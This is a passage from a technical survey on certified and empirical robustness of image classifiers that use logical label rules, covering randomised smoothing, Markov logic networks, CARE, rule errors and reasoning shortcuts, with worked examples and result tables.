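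The structure of the task also seems to matter for backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a hidden pattern later triggers a wrong answer. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) found that the network still learned to respond to the pattern across four reasoning tasks. How much the reasoning stage helped depended on the logic of the task and on which wrong answer the attacker wanted.

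## Certified robustness for classifiers with a reasoning stage

Most results so far are scores from testing a finished system against attacks, and a stronger attack could lower any of them. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label a classifier gives to a particular image. It holds against every attacker who stays within that size, including one who knows the rules and targets all the detectors at once.

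### How random noise yields a certificate

Randomised smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published it in 2019, can give almost any classifier a robustness certificate. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to each colour value in every copy, and returns the label that the copies receive most often.

A perturbation that is small compared with σ barely shifts this cloud of noisy copies. Most copies of the attacked image could equally well have come from the original, so the share of copies that receive each label can change only a little. If the top label has a share p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

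R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50% and 1.64 for 95%. With σ = 0.5 and a share of 95%, the certified radius R is 0.82.

A program can only estimate p from a sample, so it uses a lower bound and abstains if that bound is one half or less. In *CARE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 noisy copies of each animal photograph and a confidence of 99.9%. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.9993 and the radius is about 3.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying larger perturbations therefore requires more noise, which makes the image harder to recognise. At σ = 1, the standard deviation equals the full range from black to white.

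Researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

### Markov logic networks

A Markov logic network is a list of rules with a weight for each. It gives every label vector x the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ w_f · [rule f holds in x])

where the square brackets and Z have the same meaning as in KEMLP's formula. A rule with a weight of zero has no effect. As the weight grows, label vectors that break the rule become ever less probable, until the network behaves like an output layer that excludes them.

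Detectors add further weighted statements to the network. In CARE, a detector that gives *cat* a score of p adds the statement "this is a cat" with weight log(p / (1 − p)). If no rule mentions cats, the network returns p.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, certify the robustness of a classifier with a reasoning stage. They use randomised smoothing to find how far a perturbation can move each detector's score, and then bound the reasoning stage's output over all combinations of scores within those ranges.

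### Two detectors and one rule

Suppose a system has detectors for *cat* and *animal* and the rule "cat implies animal". Each detector's smoothed score is its average score over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A picture of a motorbike gets smoothed scores of 0.2 for *cat* and 0.1 for *animal*. After a perturbation of size r, a smoothed score p must lie between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, *cat* can range from 0.03 to 0.56 and *animal* from 0.01 to 0.39.

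Without the rule, there is no certificate for the absence of *cat*, because the score may exceed 0.5. Now give the rule a weight of 2.3, which makes a label vector that obeys it count ten times as much as it otherwise would. If c and a are the scores for *cat* and *animal*, adding up the four label vectors gives

P(cat) = c(1 + 9a) / (10 − 9c(1 − a))

This probability rises with both scores, so its extremes lie at the ends of the two ranges.

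| | *animal* at 0.01 | *animal* at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| ***cat* at 0.03** | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| ***cat* at 0.56** | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The highest value is 0.36, so no perturbation up to 0.5 can make the system add *cat*. The *cat* detector could not provide this certificate without the rule.

The same rule can also remove a certificate. Suppose the picture shows a cat, with smoothed scores of 0.875 for *cat* and 0.765 for *animal*, and the attacker can lower them to 0.56 and 0.39. *Cat* is safe without the rule because its score stays above 0.5, but with the rule its probability may fall to 0.36, because a low score for *animal* counts against *cat* even when the picture shows an animal. An earlier version of the paper found a similar effect in its experiments, where reasoning with only one type of rule usually certified less than using no rules when half the detectors were under attack.

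The method also overestimates the attacker. It assumes both detectors can reach the worst ends of their ranges at once, but a single perturbation would have to cause both. A missing certificate therefore does not mean a successful attack exists.

### Why larger systems are hard to check

With n detectors, there are 2ⁿ combinations of extreme scores to check. Checking even one combination can take too long, because the network's output is a sum over all label vectors. CARE's animal classifier has 163 labels, and although 50 of them are mutually exclusive species, that still leaves about 5 × 10³⁵ label vectors.

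Computing such sums is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No known method does that quickly in every case. Yang and colleagues show that checking the robustness of a Markov logic network is hard in the same sense, so they look for a bound on the worst case instead of its exact value.

The probability of a label is a fraction N/Z, where N sums over the label vectors that contain the label and Z sums over all of them. Dividing the largest possible N by the smallest possible Z gives an upper bound on this probability. In the motorbike example, these are 2.53 and 5.01, so the bound is just over 0.50, which is too high to certify the prediction. The bound is too loose because it uses two incompatible scores for *animal*, 0.39 in the numerator and 0.01 in the denominator.

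A correction can reduce this slack. Subtracting the same quantity μ · a from the logarithms of N and Z leaves the fraction unchanged, so for any number μ

log P(cat) ≤ max (log N − μ · a) − min (log Z − μ · a)

This gives the loose bound when μ = 0 and the true maximum, 0.36, when μ = 0.85. Yang and colleagues use such corrections for all the detectors and work out case by case where the extremes occur.

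Their bound removes the search over combinations of scores but still requires computing N and Z exactly, so it is practical only for systems with few labels or with rules simple enough to keep the sums manageable.

### What the tests of this bound cover

Yang and colleagues tested the approach on five datasets, which according to their code's documentation consist of road signs, pictures of primates, images of words, handwritten digits and stock news. They report significantly higher certified robustness with reasoning than with the best previous methods.

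In the earlier version's image experiments, however, the attacker's perturbation reached only 10% to 50% of the detectors. That could describe a system in which each detector has its own camera and the attacker cannot reach every camera. If all the detectors receive the same image, a perturbation reaches all of them, and a certificate that assumes half are untouched does not apply.

### Replacing exact reasoning with a learned network

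Zhang and colleagues designed CARE for systems that are too large for exact sums. Its reasoning stage is a graph neural network with a node for every label and a link between any two labels that a rule connects. Each node starts with its detector's score. The network then passes information along the links and returns a corrected probability for every label. The computation grows in proportion to the number of links rather than the number of label vectors.

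Training alternates between two steps. The program first adjusts the graph network so that its probabilities come close to those of a Markov logic network with the current rule weights. It then holds the graph network fixed and adjusts the rule weights. To make training feasible, CARE treats the labels as independent, except that the probabilities of the main classes must add up to one. Zhang and colleagues also train the graph network to label training images correctly, so it learns from examples as well as from rules.

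Zhang and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to the whole system. For each noisy copy of an image, they run all the detectors and the graph network, then count the final labels. The proof therefore covers the system as it runs, including any errors in its reasoning. If the graph network approximates the rules badly, the certified accuracy may fall, but each certificate is still valid.

For the same reason, the certificate does not show that the answer obeys the rules or matches what exact reasoning would have given. It also has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong per image, because it relies on random samples.

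Certification takes a lot of computation. The animal classifier uses a main model and 85 separate attribute detectors, all ResNet50 networks, so certifying one photograph with 10,000 noisy copies requires at least 860,000 network evaluations.

### Certified accuracy on animal photographs

Animals with Attributes 2 contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and lists which of 85 attributes each kind has. Zhang and colleagues turned the list into 1,562 rules such as "raccoon implies furry". They took 28 broader groups from WordNet and added a rule for each, such as "a big cat is a lion or a tiger". They then certified 500 test photographs, ten of each kind.

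In the main comparison, CARE has a certified accuracy of 61.8% at an L2 radius of 2.0, compared with 36.0% for the best method without a reasoning stage. CARE's figure at each radius comes from whichever of three main models did best there. The next table compares each main model on its own with the same model inside CARE, at σ = 1. All three models were trained on noisy images. One also had adversarial training, and another had a penalty for giving different answers to different noisy copies of the same image.

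| Main model | Radius 0: alone | Radius 0: in CARE | Radius 1: alone | Radius 1: in CARE | Radius 2: alone | Radius 2: in CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 59.6 | 87.0 | 40.8 | 78.2 | 22.8 | 61.0 |
| Adversarial training | 57.2 | 85.0 | 45.4 | 75.0 | 34.0 | 59.2 |
| Consistency penalty | 54.0 | 85.4 | 44.0 | 76.2 | 36.0 | 61.8 |

The gains are between 25 and 38 points at radius 2. Part of the improvement comes from better recognition of noisy pictures, since CARE already leads by 27 to 31 points at radius 0. CARE also keeps a larger share of its correct answers as the radius grows. With the first main model, it certifies 70% of them at radius 2, while the model alone certifies 38% of its own.

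A radius of 2.0 is four times the perturbation limit that Melacci and colleagues used in their ANIMALS attacks. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by only about 1.3 brightness steps.

In one uncertified example, Zhang and colleagues perturbed a picture of a dolphin by up to 6.0 until the main model labelled it a panda. The attack also disturbed the detectors for spots and paws, but those for flippers, tough skin, water and swimming were still correct, and CARE returned *dolphin*.

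### How much of the gain comes from the rules

CARE uses far more networks than the main model alone, and its detectors learn from labels for 85 attributes. Either difference could raise certified accuracy even without the rules.

Adding more networks alone helps little. Zhang and colleagues tested an ensemble, in which several networks learn the same task and vote. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, going from 3 to 30 networks raised its certified accuracy only from 46.4% to 48.2%. Extra labels also helped little when a single network had to learn everything. A main model trained on species and attributes together reached 34.0% at σ = 1 and a radius of 2.0.

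Adding detectors and their rules had a much larger effect. At the same noise level and radius, the main model trained only with noise scored 22.8% alone, 29.2% with 10 detectors, 40.8% with 30, 49.0% with 50, 57.8% with 70 and 61.0% with all of them. The 29.2% with 10 detectors is below the 36.0% that the consistency penalty achieves without any, although Zhang and colleagues state that CARE beats the other methods with only 10.

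These comparisons do not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the information in the detectors' scores. The graph network trains on labelled images, so it might learn which attributes go with which animal even without the rules. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the graph network with a simple linear classifier that receives the same scores. The linear classifier's certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 was at most 36.4% at σ = 1, and they conclude that the reasoning stage is necessary.

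Two results cast doubt on that test. With the adversarially trained main model, the linear classifier scored 52.8% at radius 0, below the 57.2% that the main model scored alone. The linear classifier receives the main model's scores and could match it by copying them, so it was probably poorly trained. For the main model trained only with noise, the published results of the linear classifier are identical to those of the network trained on species and attributes together, so at least one set is probably a mistake. A more informative comparison would keep the graph network and its training but remove or scramble the rules.

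### Why road signs gain so little

On the twelve German road signs from the KEMLP experiments, CARE uses 20 attributes and 58 rules. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. Each figure is the best result across three noise levels and, for CARE, also across three main models.

| L2 radius | Best method without a reasoning stage | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| 0.2 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
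| 0.4 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| 0.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| 1.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |

CARE leads by at most 1.4 points, or about seven of the 486 test images, and at two radii it has no lead. Some of this small difference could come from choosing the best of several versions.

The signs offer much less redundant evidence than the animals. Each animal has an average of 31 attribute rules, while each sign has fewer than four. If noise hides the outline of a sign, few other features remain to identify it. In addition, all of CARE's detectors receive the whole picture, whereas KEMLP gives its detectors only borders or outlines.

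The Word50 dataset shows how much a well-separated set of labels can help. It contains pictures of 50 five-letter words against cluttered backgrounds, and any three letters are enough to identify the word. Any two words therefore differ in at least three letters, so by Chen and Zhao's measure a reasoning stage can correct one wrong letter. At an L2 radius of 0.5, CARE reached a certified accuracy of 73.6% on whole words, compared with 24.8% for the next-best method.

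### Attacking the detectors as well

Zhang and colleagues also attacked CARE directly. In most of these tests, as with KEMLP, the attacker optimised the perturbation only against the main model. On Word50, the researchers added an attack that raised the average error across the word model and all five letter detectors.

CARE recognised far fewer words when the attacker targeted the letters as well as the word model. At the lowest noise level and an L2 size of 1.2, it recognised 80.4% of words when the attacker targeted only the word model. When the attacker also targeted the letters, its best version recognised 52.6%. Under an L∞ bound of 8/255, the figures were 81.2% and 44.2%. A stronger attack would push the detectors towards the letters of one particular wrong word instead of towards any error.

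A certificate removes the need to guess which attack is strongest, but certified accuracy is usually lower than accuracy under a specific attack. At σ = 0.5, the version of CARE with the consistency penalty withstood the joint attack of size 1.2 on 46.2% of words and had a certified accuracy of 16.2% at that radius. For about 30% of words, the attack failed but there is no proof that another attack of the same size would also fail.

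### Guarantees about several labels

CARE's certificate covers only the main label. MultiGuard (2022) certifies multi-label classifiers but uses no label rules. It applies randomised smoothing to a classifier that returns a fixed number of labels, and guarantees that those labels include at least a certain number of the image's true labels under any perturbation up to a given size.

A guarantee that some true labels will survive a perturbation does not identify which ones. For example, a classifier might be guaranteed to keep at least one of the labels *cat* and *animal* for a picture of a cat. A hierarchy rule can restore *animal* if *cat* survives, but no rule can recover *cat* if only *animal* survives. Label rules could therefore strengthen this kind of certificate, but mainly for the broader labels.

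COLEP, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2024, returns a set of possible labels for an image that has one correct label. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled images to choose how large the sets must be to contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. COLEP adds attribute detectors and a probabilistic circuit as its reasoning stage, and certifies how far an attack can reduce that rate. The guarantee applies to the average over many images, not to any particular image. Large sets can meet it without being very useful, so the size of the sets matters as much as the rate.

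Formal verifiers, such as the one Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used, can prove that a network's labels obey a rule for every permitted perturbation, which smoothing the final label cannot do. Zhang and colleagues distinguish complete verifiers, which always find a harmful perturbation if one exists, from incomplete ones, which take less computation but may fail to certify a safe image. Complete verification is NP-complete even for ordinary feed-forward networks.

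### Changes beyond the radius and false rules

A certificate doesn't cover changes larger than its radius, and some changes that would hardly affect a person's classification are much larger. Suppose a sticker covers 30 by 30 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph, less than 2% of its area, and changes every colour value there by half the brightness range. The L2 norm of this change is about 26, or 13 times the radius of 2.0 in the animal tests. Certifying against stickers requires a different kind of proof, which limits the area an attacker can change instead of the total size of the change.

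A certificate also does not show that the rules are true. If a rule is false, the reasoning stage may overrule a correct main model on a clean image, and smoothing can then certify the wrong label as stable. Certified accuracy counts this as an error because the test images have known labels, but a user with a new photograph sees only the label and its radius, and cannot tell from these whether the label is correct.

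## Incomplete, loose and wrong rules

A list of label rules can lack a rule, include a true rule that is too loose to exclude many wrong answers, or include a false rule that excludes the correct answer for some images. The table shows how one change of each kind affects the four rules about cats and motorbikes.

| Change to the list | Admissible vectors, out of 16 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
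| None | 4 | – |
| "Vehicle ⇒ not animal" is missing | 8 | An image can be both a cat and a motorbike |
| "Cat ⇒ animal" becomes "cat ⇒ animal or vehicle" | 6 | A cat can be a vehicle instead of an animal |
| "Vehicle ⇒ motorbike" joins the list | 3 | A picture of a car has no correct answer left |

If a rule is missing or loosened, the list allows wrong answers but still includes every correct one. The false rule makes the list stricter by removing a vector, but that vector is the correct one for cars, buses and bicycles.

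Missing rules make an attack easier. With the full list, an attacker who wants a cat labelled as a motorbike without breaking a rule has to flip all four labels. Without the exclusion rule, the attacker only has to add *motorbike* and *vehicle* and can leave the other two labels unchanged. If all four scores are then 0.95, the summed penalty is 1.00 with the exclusion rule but 0.10 without it, so a rejection test with a threshold of 0.3 misses the attack when the rule is missing.

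### Removing rules from ANIMALS

Melacci and colleagues used the ANIMALS photographs to measure the effect of missing rules. They removed the rules that mention mammals, the rules that mention birds, or both, and retrained the fine-tuned networks from scratch with each shorter list. They then ran their own attack, MKA, with perturbations of up to 0.5.

The full list contains 16 implications. Seven involve mammals and five involve birds, so removing both groups leaves only four. Without the bird rules, no implication involves the albatross, the ostrich or the penguin. An attack that turns an albatross into an ostrich can no longer break the rule that any bird that flies well is an albatross, because that rule has been removed.

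Rejection worked better against the black-box attacker when the list contained more rules, but it still improved accuracy with the shortest list. One reason may be the rule that exactly one species label is true, which does not mention mammals or birds and has ten times the weight of an ordinary rule.

Accuracy against the white-box attacker varied between rule lists with no clear trend. Melacci and colleagues expected this, because the attacker knows which list is in use and adjusts the labels to fit it. More rules should in principle force such an attacker to change more labels, but at this perturbation size they made no consistent difference. Additional rules therefore helped mainly against an attacker who did not know them.

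### Altered, added and loosened rules

In a second experiment, Melacci and colleagues damaged the full list in three ways, each affecting four rules.

| List | What they did | One of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | Rewrote four existing rules | Whatever has feathers is a mammal (originally: a bird) |
| Added | Kept the original rules and added four false ones | Whatever flies is a mammal |
| Loosened | Extended four conclusions with "or" | A white ungulate with black stripes is a zebra or a tiger (originally: a zebra) |

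Under black-box attack, networks trained with any of the damaged lists were less accurate than those trained with the original list. Rejection still improved accuracy considerably, though slightly less than with the original list. Altering rules reduced accuracy less than adding rules did, and loosening rules reduced it the most, with or without rejection. White-box attacks reduced accuracy by similar amounts whether or not the list was damaged.

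Adding false rules was worse than rewriting true ones, which is surprising because rewriting also loses the original rules. Chains of rules may partly explain this. Under one added rule, an even-toed mammal has feathers, and under one of the original rules, anything with feathers is a bird, so together they imply that a giraffe is a bird. In two of the altered rules, by contrast, the researchers changed only the premise, and a rule does little harm if its new premise rarely holds.

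### How a true rule can do the most damage

The loosened rules hold wherever the originals did, because every zebra is "a zebra or a tiger", but they fail to exclude particular mistakes. Suppose an attacker makes the network label a zebra as a tiger, with *tiger* at 0.95 and *zebra* at 0.05, while the premise (a white ungulate with black stripes) still holds to degree 0.9. The original rule adds 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 to the constraint loss, while the loosened rule adds only 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.04.

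Loosening also changes what the network learns from unlabelled images. Suppose the network gives a picture of a zebra 0.3 for *zebra* and 0.5 for *tiger*. The original rule pushes *zebra* up at a rate of 0.9 and leaves *tiger* alone. The loosened rule pushes *zebra* up at a rate of 0.45 and *tiger* at 0.63. On this image, the loosened rule is worse than no rule, because it strengthens the wrong answer more than the right one.

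The experiment does not show that loose rules are generally worse than false ones. Accuracy in this test counts only the species, and all four loosened rules conclude with a species, compared with two of the four rules in each of the altered and added lists. Melacci and colleagues also cite the weakened links between species in explaining the result.

### Why rejection suited the network without rules

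With the original list, rejection worked better on the network trained with the rules than on the one trained without them, but with all three damaged lists it worked better on the network trained without rules.

The false rule that anything with feathers is a mammal illustrates a likely reason. A network trained only on people's labels scores an albatross high for *feathers* and low for *mammal*, so the rule adds a similar penalty to every clean picture of a bird. A threshold chosen on clean pictures can allow for this penalty. A network trained to satisfy the rule has partly learned to label birds as mammals. This lowers its penalty on birds but makes its *mammal* and *bird* scores less reliable, and detecting an attack with the true rules depends on those scores.

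A developer who doubts some of the rules may therefore do better to use them only to reject inputs. The evidence for this comes from one dataset, one attack and one perturbation size.

### Where false rules come from

False rules about images are usually reasonable statements about the world that fail because a photograph or its labels differ from the world in some way. Few people would write an obviously false rule, such as "whatever flies is a mammal".

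Rules often fail because part of the object is hidden. Under one PASCAL-Part rule, a television monitor has a screen, but a photograph taken from behind shows none. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) built a knowledge base for CIFAR-10 in which wheels distinguish planes from ships, but they note that a plane's wheels may be retracted in a picture.

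Other rules are true only inside one dataset. "Whatever flies and lays eggs is a bird" holds for the seven species in ANIMALS but fails for butterflies. A tawny carnivore with dark spots is a cheetah in ANIMALS but could be a leopard elsewhere. PASCAL-Part has the rule that a hoof belongs to a horse, although the same dataset contains cows and sheep. Such rules can work well on test images from the same collection and then fail once the system is in use.

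Exceptions make some rules wrong even when the list of classes is complete. "Birds fly" would be a useful rule for most photographs of birds, but it is false for two of the three birds in ANIMALS.

Errors in the labels can make a true rule look false. If annotators mark a picture *cat* and forget *animal*, the training labels contradict the hierarchy rule that every cat is an animal. A training program that treats the missing label as unknown can use the rule to fill it in correctly, but if the program treats it as "absent", the label conflicts with the rule even though the rule is correct.

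A covering rule is false whenever its list is incomplete. The CIFAR-100 rule for fish lists only five kinds, so it is false for a salmon. The WordNet check that Mahmood and Elhamifar used has the same weakness. Covering rules make it harder for an attacker to switch labels off, but each new kind of object can make them false.

### Exact rules and tight rules

A list of rules is exact if it holds for every image the system may receive, and tight if it excludes most wrong answers. Exactness makes a contradiction conclusive. If a predicted label vector breaks an exact rule, at least one of its labels is wrong, so a system that refuses it never throws away a fully correct answer. An output layer built from exact rules never forbids the right answer either. (A threshold on the constraint loss lacks this guarantee, because it can also reject correct but uncertain answers.)

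Even an exact list of rules can allow wrong answers. For any picture in the four-label example, 15 of the 16 label vectors are wrong. The four rules exclude 12 of them, and an attacker can still aim for the other three. No exact list can exclude any of these three if the pictures include all four kinds of object, because each is the correct answer for some other picture.

The developer can exclude more label vectors only by assuming more about the pictures. If the system will only ever see cats and motorbikes, the developer can add "animal ⇒ cat" and "vehicle ⇒ motorbike", though the second rule is false for any photograph of a car. Two admissible vectors remain, and they differ in all four labels. By Chen and Zhao's measure, a system could then correct any single wrong label, which is impossible with the original four vectors.

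Rules about visible parts involve the same trade-off. The PASCAL-Part rule for motorbikes requires at least one of four parts, so it forbids only one of the 16 combinations of present and absent parts. A rule requiring all four would forbid 15, but it would be false for every photograph in which one of them is hidden. Melacci and colleagues expect rejection to work better with "and" in the rule's conclusion than with "or", but add that this depends on what the network learns.

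### One false rule in four mechanisms

Suppose a developer, thinking only of motorbikes, adds "vehicle ⇒ motorbike" to the four rules. The classifier then correctly scores an unperturbed picture of a car: *cat* 0.03, *animal* 0.03, *motorbike* 0.05 and *vehicle* 0.95. The effect of the false rule depends on where the developer uses it.

**As a training penalty**, the rule pulls against the labels. If a person has marked the car as a vehicle and not a motorbike, the usual supervised loss for these two labels is −log v − log(1 − m), where v and m are the scores for *vehicle* and *motorbike*. The false rule adds λ · v(1 − m). With q standing for v(1 − m), the total is

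−log q + λq

and the correct answer corresponds to q = 1. For any λ up to 1, the total is lowest at q = 1, so the labels win completely. For a larger λ, it is lowest at q = 1/λ. At λ = 3, the value that Melacci and colleagues used for CIFAR-100, the network could settle at 0.58 for *vehicle* and 0.42 for *motorbike*, or at 1 and 0.67, which makes the car a motorbike. On an unlabelled picture of a car nothing opposes the rule directly, and even a small λ pushes the scores the wrong way. Only what the network has learned from labelled cars can hold them in place.

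**In an output layer** that gives probability only to admissible vectors, the rule forbids the right answer. If the layer treats the labels as independent, it converts the car's scores into a probability of 0.97 for "motorbike and vehicle", although the raw score for *motorbike* was 0.05. This is the most damaging result of the four, and the user gets no sign of it, but the developer may notice the mistake during training because the correct labels for a car have zero probability, which makes the loss infinite.

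In a rejection test, the rule raises the summed penalty for the car from 0.10 to 1.01. With a threshold of 0.3, the system rejects every clean picture of a car. If cars are common among the validation images, the developer will raise the threshold until most car pictures pass, which lets real attacks pass too. For example, if an attacker suppresses the *animal* label on a picture of a cat, leaving *cat* at 0.95, *animal* at 0.05 and the other two scores at 0.03 each, the summed penalty is also 1.01.

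False rules do less harm in a longer list. Melacci and colleagues explain that rejection still worked with their damaged lists because it combines the violations of all the rules, so the true rules partly compensate for the false ones. They also plan a test that learns from the violation of each rule separately. It could learn to ignore a rule that clean images often break.

**With a learned weight**, the rule can lose its influence. In the road-sign pipeline KEMLP, for example, Gürel and colleagues fit the weights to the training images. For a permissive rule such as "the word STOP implies a stop sign", considered apart from the other components, the best weight is

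w = log( t(1 − f) / (f(1 − t)) )

where t is the detector's truth rate and f its false rate. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the weight is 4.4. With t = 0.6 and f = 0.4, it is 0.8. If the evidence is as common on other signs as on stop signs, the two rates are equal and the weight is zero, so the pipeline ignores the rule.

The weight can correct a wrong rule only if the training images include counterexamples. If they contain no vehicles other than motorbikes, "vehicle ⇒ motorbike" is true of every image and gets a large weight. Rules that are true only in the dataset therefore keep large weights, although they are among the most likely to fail later.

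The mechanisms also differ in how easily a developer can remove a false rule. The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that a rule used as a training penalty is hidden in the network's weights, whereas a developer can change an explicit rule at test time without retraining. A developer can remove a rule from a rejection test by deleting it and choosing a new threshold, but has to retrain the network if the rule was used as a training penalty.

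### Rules that a program extracts

A program that extracts rules from data is likely to produce more false ones than an expert would. Melacci and colleagues mention that they are working on special networks for extracting label rules. *NeuralFastLAS* (2023) describes a system that learns the rules and the network together. The system starts from a large set of candidate rules, many of them incorrect, which make the training loss very noisy. To compensate, it learns a probability for each candidate, much as KEMLP learns a weight for each rule.

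The method addresses noise in training, not attacks. Random noise does not capture how an attacker could benefit from extracted rules. A program extracts these rules from regularities in the training labels, and the same regularities shape the network's errors. If most training pictures of boats also show water, both the network and the rules may link the two labels, and an attack that changes both labels would then look consistent with the rules.

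### Rules that hold with the wrong meanings

A network can learn the wrong meanings for its outputs even when the rules are true, as in the earlier example with four digits. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), shortcuts can arise whenever the intermediate concepts have no direct supervision.

The CIFAR-100 rules alone do not determine which output stands for which class. They specify only which five classes belong to each of the twenty superclasses, and that classes on the same level exclude one another. A network could swap *shark* and *trout* throughout, or exchange all the fish for all the trees, without breaking a rule. There are (5!)²⁰ × 20!, or about 10⁶⁰, such renamings. Melacci and colleagues avoided this problem because 30% of their training images had complete labels, which fix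 the meaning of every output. The risk is greater for auxiliary labels that nobody has marked on any image.

Takemura and colleagues search for shortcuts by finding every assignment of meanings to outputs that satisfies the rules. If the intended assignment is the only solution, there are no shortcuts. They tested eight benchmark tasks and required each output to have a different meaning. Two tasks had no shortcuts and two had exactly one. Two tasks about simple geometric scenes had 3,455 and 5,759, and two driving tasks with 21 outputs each reached 10,000, where the program stopped counting. For these last four tasks, the researchers derived the rules from only two to eight synthetic examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

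Checking whether any two meanings can be swapped is not enough, because the rules may still allow three or more meanings to change together. In one example, three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say that each output is one more than the previous one, with 0 counted as one more than 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but adding one to all three, so that 0, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 0, satisfies every rule even though every meaning is wrong.

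Adding rules can only reduce the number of shortcuts, as long as the intended meanings satisfy the rules. Takemura and colleagues assume throughout that they do, and their program reports an error if they don't. A false rule excludes the intended assignment of meanings, so any assignment that still satisfies all the rules is a shortcut.

A few labels are often a more direct remedy. In the four-digit example, learning that the first output means 0 reduces the eight possible assignments to two, and learning that the next output means 1 leaves only the correct assignment. For one of the driving tasks, however, the repair program had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs. That test let several outputs share a meaning, which allows more shortcuts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train the network to satisfy the rules while also taking into account how similar each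 input is to a handful of labelled examples. They report that this effectively avoids shortcuts even with very little labelled data.

### Shortcuts under attack

Richards and colleagues tested whether shortcuts matter for robustness. They compared ordinary networks with systems in which a network predicts concepts and a logic program derives the answer from those concepts. Their white-box attacker had access to both parts. On CIFAR-10, the network predicted 11 concepts, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.03, close to the usual 8/255.

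Across the tasks tested, systems that had taken shortcuts were as accurate as the alternatives on clean inputs but more vulnerable to attack. Clean accuracy therefore does not reveal the problem, and a developer has to inspect the concepts, which these systems at least make possible.

A false rule might lead the network to learn a shortcut, as the plane with retracted wheels suggests. If training rewards only the right class, the network has to output *has wheels* for a plane in flight, even though no wheels are visible. It can do so by responding to the wings or the sky. *Has wheels* then adds no independent evidence, and an attacker who perturbs the wings may change it along with everything else that depends on them.

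Richards and colleagues found that explicit reasoning made systems more robust on tasks with a known operation, such as adding digits, but not in general. On photographs of leaves, where the rules concern shape, margin and texture, the attacks succeeded every time at a perturbation limit of 0.03, so the researchers reduced the limit to 2/255 to see any differences between the models. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* finds a related limitation when attackers alter the training data. The rules block wrong answers that contradict them, but attackers can still cause wrong answers that the rules allow.
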